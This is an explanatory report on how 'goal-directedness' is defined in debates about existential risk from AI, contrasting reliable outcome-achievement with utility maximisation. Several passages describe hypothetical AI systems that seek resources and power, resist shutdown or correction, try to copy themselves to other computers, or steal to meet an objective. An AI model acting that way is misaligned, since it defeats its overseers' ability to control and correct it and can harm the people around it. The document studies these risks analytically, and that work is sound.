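# Goal-directedness as reliably achieving outcomes, and whether economic pressure favours it

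## Where the question comes from

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), goal-directedness is a system's tendency to bring about a particular outcome. In the weakest sense of the word, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably makes an outcome happen, whatever goes on inside it. In the strongest, it always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure of how good every possible outcome is. The difference matters because a widely discussed argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from the premise that advanced systems will be goal-directed. One of the main reasons for accepting that premise is that people will pay for such systems, but the systems they pay for may not be goal-directed in the sense that the rest of the argument requires.

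### The three-step case for catastrophic risk

Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies how AI may develop and what may follow from it. Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, introduced her as someone who had surveyed AI researchers about when they expected superhuman AI, collected data on how fast AI tends to progress, and looked for weak points in the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. A year later she wrote those weak points up. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, began by stating the case she meant to test ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster). She had pieced it together from reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI, and it runs in three steps:

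1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it from humans.

"Superhuman" sets a fairly modest bar here. Grace means a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

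The second step rests mostly on how hard it is to choose a good goal. Nobody has a usable way to make a machine pursue what humans want, and a goal that differs from human goals may conflict with them sharply, since most goals give a reason to gain control of resources. It is easy to find goals that work well for a while and then become disastrous. For example, a system whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck everything else. Even if people agreed on a good goal, training might leave the system with a different one.

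The third step of the case includes a fast route and a slow one. A superhuman system might destroy humanity quickly, by designing very powerful technology or by rapidly and repeatedly improving itself. Or many such systems might accumulate power and resources over time, because their greater intelligence would give them an advantage over people at each stage.

This report mostly concerns the first step, for which Grace lists three reasons. The economic one is that goal-directed behaviour is valuable. A buyer can give a goal-directed system an objective and the system will achieve it, whereas a system without goals might do almost the same mental work but would need a person to decide what the objective requires and ask for each piece. For example, software that lists flights leaves the planning to the traveller, while software that she can tell to get her to Lisbon by Friday for under 300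 euros does both the searching and the planning. Grace attributes the commercial appeal of goal-directedness to this saved work.

Her next reason is that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody set out to make them. In machine learning, developers adjust a system automatically, over many rounds, until it scores well on examples or tasks. Her last reason comes from coherence arguments, which hold roughly that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to change itself until they are consistent. On this view, a system with some goal-directedness would tend to acquire more.

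Grace objects that these three forces may not all push towards the same thing. Commerce might favour one property, training another and coherence a third, though people call all of them "goal-directedness". The second step depends on a strong version of the property, because most goals are dangerous only in a system that will take any effective opportunity to advance them, including ones far from anything its makers had in mind. If the first step establishes only a mild tendency to get things done and the second assumes relentless pursuit, both steps could be true in their own terms without the conclusion following.

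She also objected that people who make the argument usually don't specify how strong the pressure towards goal-directedness is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. If the pressure is real but weak, it might take so long to produce a dangerous system that nobody has reason to worry about it. She thought that gaps in the argument might well have answers she had not come across, and she concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

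### The reply, and a later restatement

Grace published her essay on 14 October 2022. Five days later, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied with *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They proposed to settle the ambiguity by using "goal-directed" only in its weak sense, for a system that fairly reliably achieves some objective, and argued that economic pressure clearly favours such systems. They then rebuilt the rest of the case without the stronger sense, arguing that the danger comes from the difficulty of what people will ask AI systems to do. As objectives get harder, they argued, systems will have to find new ways to achieve them, and many of those ways will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

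Grace disagrees with Jenner and Treutlein about whether weak goal-directedness is enough for the argument to hold. Grace accepts that there are incentives to build useful AI that pursues goals in some sense, and Jenner and Treutlein do not claim that the market demands the strongest kind of goal-directedness.

Grace later weakened the first step. The 2022 outline had claimed that any given superhuman system was likely to be goal-directed. In 2024 she restated the case with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which claims only that at least some such systems are likely to be. *Argument for AI x-risk* counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. This definition explicitly includes humans, whose choices are often inconsistent but who still,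 on the whole, bring about certain outcomes.

The change makes the first step much easier to accept, but the second now needs more support. AI Impacts kept the old objection on its list of open problems, and illustrated it with a horse, which is weakly goal-directed and plausibly worth far more to its owner than a version of the same animal that zealously optimised for something. It judged the overall argument "suggestive but not watertight".

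### Objectives, policies and utilities

Both sides of the exchange use a small vocabulary from decision theory (the study of how to choose well) and from machine learning.

An *objective*, often written O, is the outcome that a system is said to bring about. For a household thermostat, O might be a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A *policy* is the rule for what the system does in every situation it could meet. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, define it as a mapping from states to actions. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 68 degrees and off otherwise. A device that also opened and closed the windows would have a longer policy but the same objective.

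A policy covers situations that have not yet arisen as well as those that have, so someone who watches a system for a week sees only a sample of its policy. For example, the thermostat's two-line rule already determines that it will run the heating without pause if somebody leaves the front door open in January, even if the owner has never seen this happen.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It specifies how much a slightly cold room matters compared with a large heating bill, whereas an objective by itself only separates cases where O happens from cases where it does not. The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish. For example, a person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a utility function that assigns the gift a higher number.

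Choices become harder when nobody knows which outcome an action will lead to. The usual answer is to weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, which gives the action's *expected utility*. In symbols, for an action A and possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = the sum, over all o, of P(o given A) × U(o),

where P is the probability of the outcome if the action is taken and U is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of someone about to go for a long walk, with a 60 per cent chance of rain, who must decide whether to carry an umbrella:

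| Action | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so the theory recommends it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds the rain less and scores the outcomes 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now comes out ahead, at 4.4 against 4. (Doubling every score, or adding ten to each, would change nothing.)

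A *utility maximiser* is a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given a single utility function and its beliefs about the world. In an extreme case, the objective O is all that matters to the system, and its utility function assigns 1 to any outcome in which O happens and 0 to all others. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that O happens if the system takes it. A system that makes O 95 per cent likely and stops there is reliable by any ordinary standard. A maximiser with this utility function would not stop there if some further action raised the probability to 96 per cent, because its utility function gives no weight to anything except O.

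### What a system does and what is inside it

People can use any of these terms to describe how a system behaves or to make a claim about how it works inside, and the two uses are easy to confuse. For example, one thermostat might contain a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a circuit, while another contains a chip that compares a sensor reading with a stored number, 68. Someone who recorded the room's temperature for a month might find no difference between them, but only the chip holds anything like a written statement of its target that an engineer could find and read.

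The same distinction is an old one in the theory of human choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, expected utility theory can be a standard for how people ought to decide or an account of how they do decide. It can also be a device for predicting their choices, and a successful prediction would not show that anybody's mind contains a table of utilities. (As it happens, the theory mispredicts people's choices in many real situations.)

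In AI research the two uses have become two approaches. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* describes a behavioural approach, which predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had goals, and a mechanistic approach, which looks at how a goal is represented and used within the system. The paper draws an analogy with two designs from computer science for a very simple machine that reads symbols one at a time. In the deterministic design each symbol leads to exactly one next step, while in the nondeterministic design it may allow several. Any nondeterministic machine can be translated into a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same inputs, so calling a machine nondeterministic must mean more than that it gives certain answers.

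Jenner and Treutlein chose the behavioural sense because they did not want their argument to depend on systems representing their goals internally, though they thought goal-directed systems probably would. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that part of the reason for studying goals is to detect those that have emerged in a system without anyone specifying them. Accounts written for that purpose usually treat a goal as the cause of the behaviour. A behavioural definition leaves out causes, which makes it easier to say that a system is goal-directed but harder to predict what it will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it.

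### Where the sides part

Four questions divide those who think the weak sense is enough from those who doubt it.

1. Can an observer read a system's goals from its behaviour? The behavioural definition presupposes that one can say which outcome a system reliably brings about. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* disputes this, and argues that neither watching a system nor probing its internal states yields an objective measure.

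2. What does the market reward? Jenner and Treutlein answer that it rewards reliable results. Grace agrees up to a point, but holds that buyers also dislike unwelcome surprises, and that the most profitable system may therefore stop well short of maximising anything.

3. Do hard objectives force a system to find new methods? Jenner and Treutlein regard this as close to true by definition wherever the objective is something that humanity cannot at present achieve. For the more ordinary work that makes up much of the economy, Grace can imagine systems that get results by following patterns their designers built in, without ever looking for a strange new route.

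4. Does greater capability bring coherence? If systems come to act more like utility maximisers simply by becoming more capable, then a customer's preference for something milder may not count for much. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction and asks how strong it is. Jenner and Treutlein leave coherence out of their argument, though they allow that it could become important in judging whether a system trained to accept correction would go on accepting it.

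## Goal-directedness defined by what a system reliably brings about

In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein call an AI system goal-directed if it "ensures fairly reliably that some objective will be achieved". They equate this with strongly increasing the chance that an objective O occurs, and they apply it to the ordinary task of driving a car from one place to another. They agree with Grace that a system could drive a car without being dangerous, so a system can be goal-directed in their sense and harmless. The definition also covers a person and an AI system taken together, where the AI only suggests plans and the person carries them out.

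A year later Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a close relative of this definition. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, wrote that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose that a blender spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. People might then start to talk about its goals, whatever mechanism turned out to be responsible. Soares's other example is a chess program. If it wins however its opponent moves, then it reliably steers the board into positions where the opponent is in checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. He makes no claim that anything inside the program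 resembles human desire, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree. (He went on to argue that systems cannot become good at long tasks without coming to want things in this sense, which is a separate claim.)

The definitions of "goal-directed" and "wanting" differ mainly in what they specify, although "wanting" sounds stronger. Jenner and Treutlein specify how often the outcome must follow, while Soares specifies the circumstances in which it must follow. Anyone applying either definition to a real system has to supply the part it leaves open.

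### From a clause to a calculation

The objective O has to be something an observer can check, such as "the parcel is at the customer's door by six o'clock".

The definition also needs a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. The sun rises every day that a thermostat is running, but the thermostat doesn't bring this about, because the sun would have risen anyway. The baseline also determines how much a system contributes to an outcome. If a neighbour would have delivered 80% of the parcels anyway, a robot that delivers 95% of them has raised the chance of delivery by 15 percentage points.

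The observer then needs a range of circumstances, together with some idea of how common each one is. For a robot these might include rain, a flat battery and a closed road. For each circumstance c, the question is how much the system adds:

gain(c) = P(O with the system, in c) − P(O without it, in c).

One can average the gains over the whole range, weighting each by how often its circumstance occurs. Someone worried about the worst case might use the smallest gain instead. Jenner and Treutlein give no formula or threshold for "fairly reliably", so this is only one way to make their definition precise.

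A made-up example shows how much depends on the range. Suppose a company tests two delivery robots in a town where nobody else would carry the parcels, so the baseline is zero. One robot follows a fixed sequence of moves. The other plans a new route when it meets an obstruction, but does slightly worse on a clear run because its planning sometimes goes wrong.

| Robot | Success on open roads | Success on blocked roads | Average if 5% of days have a blocked road | Average if 50% do |
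|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed moves | 98% | 10% | 93.6% | 54% |
| Replans | 95% | 90% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

The first average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 = 93.6, and the others follow in the same way. When blocked roads are rare, the robots differ by about one percentage point, and a customer who saw only the averages would have little reason to prefer either. When half of all days have a blocked road, the gap is 38.5 points. If roads are blocked on fewer than about one day in 28, the robot with fixed moves has the higher average.

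"Reliably" therefore means little until somebody states the range of situations. An ordinary blender produces apple pulp nearly every time if its owner always fills it with apples and plugs it in, and within that narrow range it easily meets Jenner and Treutlein's definition. It no longer meets the definition if the range includes kitchens where the apples are in the pantry and the blender is unplugged. Soares mentions obstacles, which rules out the narrow range, so his definition corresponds more closely to the column for blocked roads than to either average.

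### Torpedoes, falcons and the water in the blood

The idea is much older than the debate about AI risk. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

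*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) examines an object's outputs and how they relate to its inputs, and deliberately leaves out its internal structure. It calls an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.

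They thought only some machines qualify. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun itself works. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify. It works by negative feedback, using the distance between its course and the target as a signal to correct the course. The three admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but kept the concept because they found it useful.

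The philosopher Ernest Nagel returned to the subject in a series of lectures in 1977. According to Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Nagel compared three accounts of what makes a process goal-directed. One takes human intention as the model, and it fits badly with plants and single-celled organisms. Another looks for an inner program that controls the process, as the genetic code might. Nagel objected that people ascribe goals to behaviour without any chance to examine such a program, and Suppes agreed with him. Nagel himself preferred to define goal-directedness by how a system as a whole behaves, and he relied chiefly on two tests, plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states them roughly as follows:

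- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

Tugby's example is a falcon that heads towards prey from wherever it starts in a grassy field, adjusting its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Nagel's example is the system that keeps the water content of human blood at about 90%. When a person drinks or sweats, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the level returns to normal.

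Both tests concern the range of circumstances in which a system achieves an outcome. A delivery robot is plastic if it can reach its destination from any of six depots, and persistent if it finds another route when a road closes in front of it. The robot with fixed moves has almost no persistence, so its success rate falls sharply when roads are blocked.

A more recent essay, *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, applies a similar pair of properties to AI. It begins with the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps from the lever, an observer who expects it to walk six steps and press the lever is treating it as directed towards an end, while an observer who expects it to walk three steps and wave a paw in the air is not. The essay calls a system behaviourally flexible if it gets round obstacles to its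 end, and internally coherent if, at least within some set of environments, its parts work together towards a single end.

A system can be flexible without being coherent, and vice versa. A cactus grows spines that help it survive, but it isn't flexible, because it keeps growing them in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it. A very resourceful system whose aims kept changing would be flexible but not very coherent. An ant infected with certain parasites forages by day but climbs to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may swallow it, so nobody could predict its behaviour over a whole day by assuming it had a single goal.

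*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that developers are training systems built on language models to have both properties. Such a system pushes towards the end set by a user's request, and it is supposed to cope with problems such as code that fails to run. O is harder to state for these systems than for a falcon because the end changes with every request. An observer can treat each request as having its own objective, or treat "the user gets what they asked for" as one objective covering them all.

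### Marbles and thermostats

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and if somebody flicks it on the way down, it rolls back. A pendulum blown by gusts of wind also returns to its lowest point. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that almost anything that settles into an equilibrium will pass, including a vast number of things that nobody would call goal-directed.

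Nagel tried to exclude them with a further condition, that the variables which control the process must be independent of one another. Bedau goes through several readings of this and finds that each lets in the wrong things or keeps out the right ones:

- Requiring any two independent variables excludes a simple pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
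- Requiring two independent forces that pull the system back excludes the rubber-band pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
- Requiring those forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes Nagel's own example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- Requiring the forces that disturb a system to be independent of those that restore it excludes most real cases, because a working goal-directed system matches its corrections to the disturbances.

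Nagel later made an exception for any match that the system's own organisation brings about. But a marble rolls back only because the bowl has sides, and it would no longer roll back if somebody broke the bowl, so the marble and its bowl again count as goal-directed.

Bedau gives two reasons against the simplest reply, which is to accept the marble as goal-directed. First, as Nagel conceded, the concept would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Second, a faulty system would count as directed towards the wrong goal, because it would be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

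Neither problem is serious for Jenner and Treutlein, because their argument depends on how difficult O is to achieve, not on dividing nature into things that have goals and things that do not. Getting a marble to the bottom of a bowl is among the easiest objectives. Stating the range of conditions under which a system achieves O also allows for degrees of goal-directedness. The marble recovers from a flick, but not from a tilt of the bowl or a lump of chewing gum on its side, whereas a falcon can deal with a great variety of obstacles. A faulty thermostat stuck at 85 degrees will overheat the room whatever number is on the dial, so someone who wants to know what will happen should take 85 as its objective. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener made a similar point in 1950 about a weapon, which might be organised to kill innocent people although its designer never intended it.

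A stricter reply adds a test of usefulness. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has goals when attributing goals to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. On this test a chess program can have goals, such as capturing the opponent's queen, but a table has none. The marble would presumably fail too, since gravity already explains everything it does. Dung also excludes a pocket calculator, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A literal reading of Jenner and Treutlein's account would include the calculator, because for millions of different sums it raises the chance that the right answer appears on its display from almost nothing to near certainty. The calculator is not persistent, though, since it displays the answer to the wrong sum if a user presses the wrong key.

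The thermostat is a harder case than the marble, because Wiener used it as a standard example of negative feedback, alongside the way the body brings down a fever. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should fear a property that a thermostat has. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that such systems have a rudimentary kind of goal-directedness. They reserve a more advanced kind for systems that model what their actions would lead to and plan accordingly, rather than merely responding to outside influences. Dung draws a similar line with what he calls goal-directed control, in which a system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then selects the action with the highest expected value.

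These distinctions are sensible, but they concern what goes on inside a system, so a definition that includes them is no longer purely behavioural. Jenner and Treutlein can still count the thermostat as goal-directed and say that it is harmless for the same reason as the marble, because warming a room is easy. That is consistent, but it means that knowing a system is goal-directed helps very little in judging whether it is dangerous, which depends almost entirely on how difficult its objective is.

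### Targets that a system never reaches

A definition based on success has an obvious problem with systems that fail to reach their goals. Salmon return to the stream where they hatched, and Okasha, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), raises the case of a salmon heading for a stream that has dried up. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described a machine that steers towards a moving light but turns too sharply, so that it overshoots by more with each correction and eventually misses altogether. It seems natural to say that the salmon was aiming at its stream and the machine at the light, though neither arrives.

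Failure also makes it hard to tell what the goal was. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching is equally consistent with the cat being after a mouse or a bird.

The usual reply is to look at what the system would have done in other circumstances. The cat was after a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared. Tugby shows how hard it is to state this without exceptions. Suppose that when the mouse appeared, the cat's owner would have put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. A defender can stipulate that the cat's psychology stays the same, but other interference leaves an animal's psychology alone. For example, prey might cast strange shadows that make a bird of prey miss every time. The test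 can also attribute a goal that the animal doesn't have. A bird that aims to kill but always strikes slightly off target would behave exactly as if its goal were to wound. If the defender adds that the outcome would follow unless something prevented it, the account becomes trivially true of everything.

"Fairly reliably" avoids some of these difficulties because it requires success in a good share of circumstances, not all. Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility, have similarly proposed that a thing is disposed to do something if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Tugby attributes this proposal to Manley and Wasserman and considers it one of the more promising, though he adds that it too faces a worry about triviality. Similarly, the salmon is directed towards its stream because in most years, when the stream has water in it, salmon get there, even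 if the occasional one is caught and eaten.

The difficulty is then choosing which cases are relevant. Someone who counts only the years when the stream has water has already assumed that the salmon is heading for the stream. The proposal also doesn't help with the bird that always wounds, since the bird wounds in nearly every case.

Jenner and Treutlein could accept that a system which never achieves O is not goal-directed towards O. This is reasonable for an argument about what AI systems will bring about, because an outcome that never happens does no harm. It is less satisfactory for someone looking for early warnings. A system that repeatedly tries to copy itself to another computer and always fails would not count as goal-directed towards copying itself until a more capable version succeeded.

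### Several outcomes at once

A system that achieves what its owner wants also brings about many other outcomes. The robot that replans delivers parcels, but it also wears down its tyres and drains its battery. Jenner and Treutlein require only that a system reliably achieve *some* objective, so they do not have to choose between these outcomes, and a literal reader could call the robot goal-directed towards all of them.

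Persistence helps to rule out side effects. If a mechanic fits tyres that do not wear, the robot will do nothing to wear them down, but if somebody blocks its road, it will look for another. Persistence is less useful for separating outcomes that are more closely linked. Suppose the robot's software logs a delivery whenever a parcel reaches a door. The arrival and the log entry then happen together on every trip, and the robot overcomes the same obstacles to reach both. To find out which of them its behaviour follows, somebody would have to separate them, perhaps by introducing a fault that logs the delivery halfway there, and see whether the robot continues to the door.

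Biologists face the same problem and sometimes solve it the same way. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over a day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. He held that its biological function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators, but the lamps still let an experimenter change the light without changing whatever usually accompanies it. He suggests that where one outcome causes the next, which of them people call the goal may be partly a matter of convention.

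Soares treats this as a central feature of AI, not a technical nuisance. He thinks a capable system is very unlikely to robustly pursue exactly the outcome its programmers intended, and will more probably pursue a mix of things that accompanied that outcome in training. He compares this with human evolution. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Then humans invented birth control, which showed that they had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and the admiration of friends, that used to result in passing on their genes.

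### Leaving out the inner workings

Defenders of the behavioural definition have several reasons not to require looking inside a system, even though it is hard to read goals from behaviour. Nagel wanted a single account that would apply to people, to organisms without intentions and to machines, which have little in common internally. Like Suppes, he also thought that people can identify goal-directed behaviour without seeing what controls it. Jenner and Treutlein think that new ways of achieving difficult objectives are dangerous whether or not the system that finds them is a utility maximiser. If they are right, researchers can make an argument about risk before they agree on how to find a goal inside a neural network.

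Okasha finds Nagel's point about observation unconvincing, because he thinks Nagel confuses how people can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. People usually recognise water by its look and taste, but that does not show that look and taste make it water. Okasha argues that many different goals can fit the same behaviour. If goal-directed processes share anything real, he thinks, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. He also points out that people, the clearest example of creatures with goals, are often not very persistent, and change their minds or give up.

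This objection is strong against a theory of what goals are, but weaker against Jenner and Treutlein, who chose their definition to support an argument about risk. Okasha also describes a case that creates a problem for predicting behaviour. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when they lose sight of the prey, and they appear to scan the ground before they set off, as if planning a route. Experiments have shown that they follow a rule of thumb, choosing which way to move at each moment according to whether they can see horizontal lines. Where these spiders normally hunt, the rule leads them to their prey by the most direct route, much as a plan would. An observer who thought they were planning would expect them to do equally well where the horizontal lines led somewhere else.

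Similarly, a delivery robot that plans from a map and one that has memorised a detour for every road closure in the test could both succeed on 90% of blocked roads. They would behave differently only at closures that nobody has tested, which the 90% does not measure. It also does not show what a system would do in situations much further from the test, including the one that worries Soares most, in which people try to shut the system down and become another obstacle. A critical review posted below his essay argues that a system might pursue a distant outcome very flexibly and still not resist shutdown, either because it also cares about acting with integrity and gives that more weight when the two conflict, or because of how its pursuit of the outcome works internally. Soares expects a system that is good at removing obstacles to treat people like any other obstacle. Both are predictions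 about situations outside the tested range, so success within that range does not favour either.

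## How a utility maximiser differs

Someone who knows only that a robot reliably delivers parcels can't be sure what it will do in situations where nobody has tested it. But a utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so anyone who knew its utility function and beliefs could work out what it would do in any situation, including ones its makers never imagined.

Many people who worry about AI think utility maximisation is the kind of goal-directedness that matters. A system that has preferences about outcomes and ranks all its options consistently has a reason to take any opportunity to get an outcome it prefers, whether or not anyone asked it to. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects a popular argument for expecting such systems, but he summarises what the argument's supporters usually predict, which is that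 maximisers are likely to seek power and resources and to resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Grace accepts that maximisation would have effects like these for many utility functions. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with a world of red cubes, but they will come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

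Suppose a delivery robot passes an open garage with a spare battery inside, and taking the battery would raise the chance of an on-time delivery from 95% to 96%. If the robot is a maximiser whose utility function assigns 1 to an on-time delivery and 0 to everything else, it takes the battery. Its makers could try to prevent this by subtracting 0.05 for theft. The robot would then leave the battery alone, because 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91, which is less than 0.95. But if its own battery were nearly flat, and theft would raise the chance from 40% to 96%, it would steal, because 0.91 is more than 0.40. A maximiser weighs theft against delivery in this way, so the makers have to set a penalty that gives the right result in every situation the robot could meet.

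A robot that is merely reliable might drive past the garage every day because nothing in its design connects garages with deliveries. A system can tend to produce an outcome O in many circumstances and still ignore most of the effective ways to produce it, so Grace rejects the idea that any system inclined towards an outcome must respond to whatever would help bring it about. A maximiser applies one evaluation to everything by definition, but no law of nature requires other systems to do so.

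### From the thermostat to the mining empire

Grace uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes towards a goal but isn't a utility maximiser. On this definition every existing goal-directed thing, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara that makes this point more precise. For certain simple classes of utility function, a computer can find the best choices in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a large class of other functions it cannot, so it has to approximate.

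Suppose a system faces 60 yes-or-no choices. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, the system can make each one separately. But if each choice can affect the value of all the others in arbitrary ways, the system may have to compare 2^60 combinations, which is more than a billion billion.

Grace arranges pseudo-agents on a spectrum by how closely they resemble a utility maximiser. A thermostat is at one end. A thermostat with a better method for adjusting the heat is a little further along, followed by one that also controls the windows intelligently. A system near the other end looks everywhere for affordable ways to keep the room at 68 degrees, and might upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the culture of the people who live there and build a mining empire. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but are already enough like maximisers to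 be alarming.

She also doubts that systems fall along a single spectrum, because a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may be quite separate from how consistently it evaluates things now. For example, a person with inconsistent preferences might work hard to reconcile them, while a machine with consistent preferences might be unable to revise them.

*Weak pseudo-agents* are systems that strongly raise the chance of some objective while acting less like maximisers than humans do. They might never search for new ways to achieve the objective, or try to pursue it more consistently. Grace's example is a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Its designers could choose reflexes that together fairly consistently produce a tidy house. The robot probably wouldn't find a strange new way to tidy, or tidy reliably in a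 very unfamiliar house. It would also face no pressure to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes led it to examine and alter its own thinking.

A weak pseudo-agent can cope with a good deal of novelty, as long as the new situation is made up of familiar parts. If 20 objects can each be in any of 10 places, the room has 10^20 possible arrangements, far too many to write a reflex for each. But one reflex for each object in each place comes to only 200, and those will handle most arrangements that the designers never considered. They will fail where objects interact, for example when the robot has to move a chair before it can reach a sock.

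Pseudo-agents can also be sophisticated. Grace imagines AI systems that work to make Walmart as profitable as possible by planning strategy and forecasting business conditions. They don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they follow the pattern of someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and inventing such technology isn't part of that pattern.

These examples show that a system can be reliable without being a maximiser. A maximiser can also be unreliable, because expected utility depends on its beliefs and abilities. A delivery robot with an out-of-date map might correctly calculate that the bridge offers the best chance of an on-time delivery, then find the bridge gone. A maximiser that cared only about preventing an earthquake would take the most promising action available, but the earthquake would probably happen anyway.

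### Any behaviour maximises something

The definition of a maximiser has a surprising weakness, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used to attack a common argument about AI risk. Take any policy at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

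A system that follows the policy gets the highest possible score at every step, so it is a perfect maximiser of U. (If the system's actions can lengthen or shorten its own life, the score has to drop to 0 for good after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the system might gain by departing once and surviving to collect more points.)

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. This robot has no use for spare parts or a secure supply of electricity, but a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might look for both.

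The claim that a system maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. To get a prediction from it, someone has to restrict which utility functions the system might have. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suggests basing these restrictions on how developers train present systems, or on general reasons to expect simple utility functions. He points out that this removes part of utility theory's appeal, which was that it seemed to yield predictions about advanced AI from very few assumptions. The predictions now depend on knowing a good deal about the AI in advance.

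In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees with Shah that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, but thinks this misses an important connection. He proposes that a system seems goal-directed to someone if the best way for that person to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser of some particular utility function. In most contexts, asking which move would help a chess program win is a much better way to predict its next move than working through its source code by hand. Treating a bottle cap as a maximiser doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

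Fernandez also gives a version that depends less on the observer, in which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a utility maximiser. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "it twitches again" over and over. Another could model the entire world and compute which action best serves the robot's utility function. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

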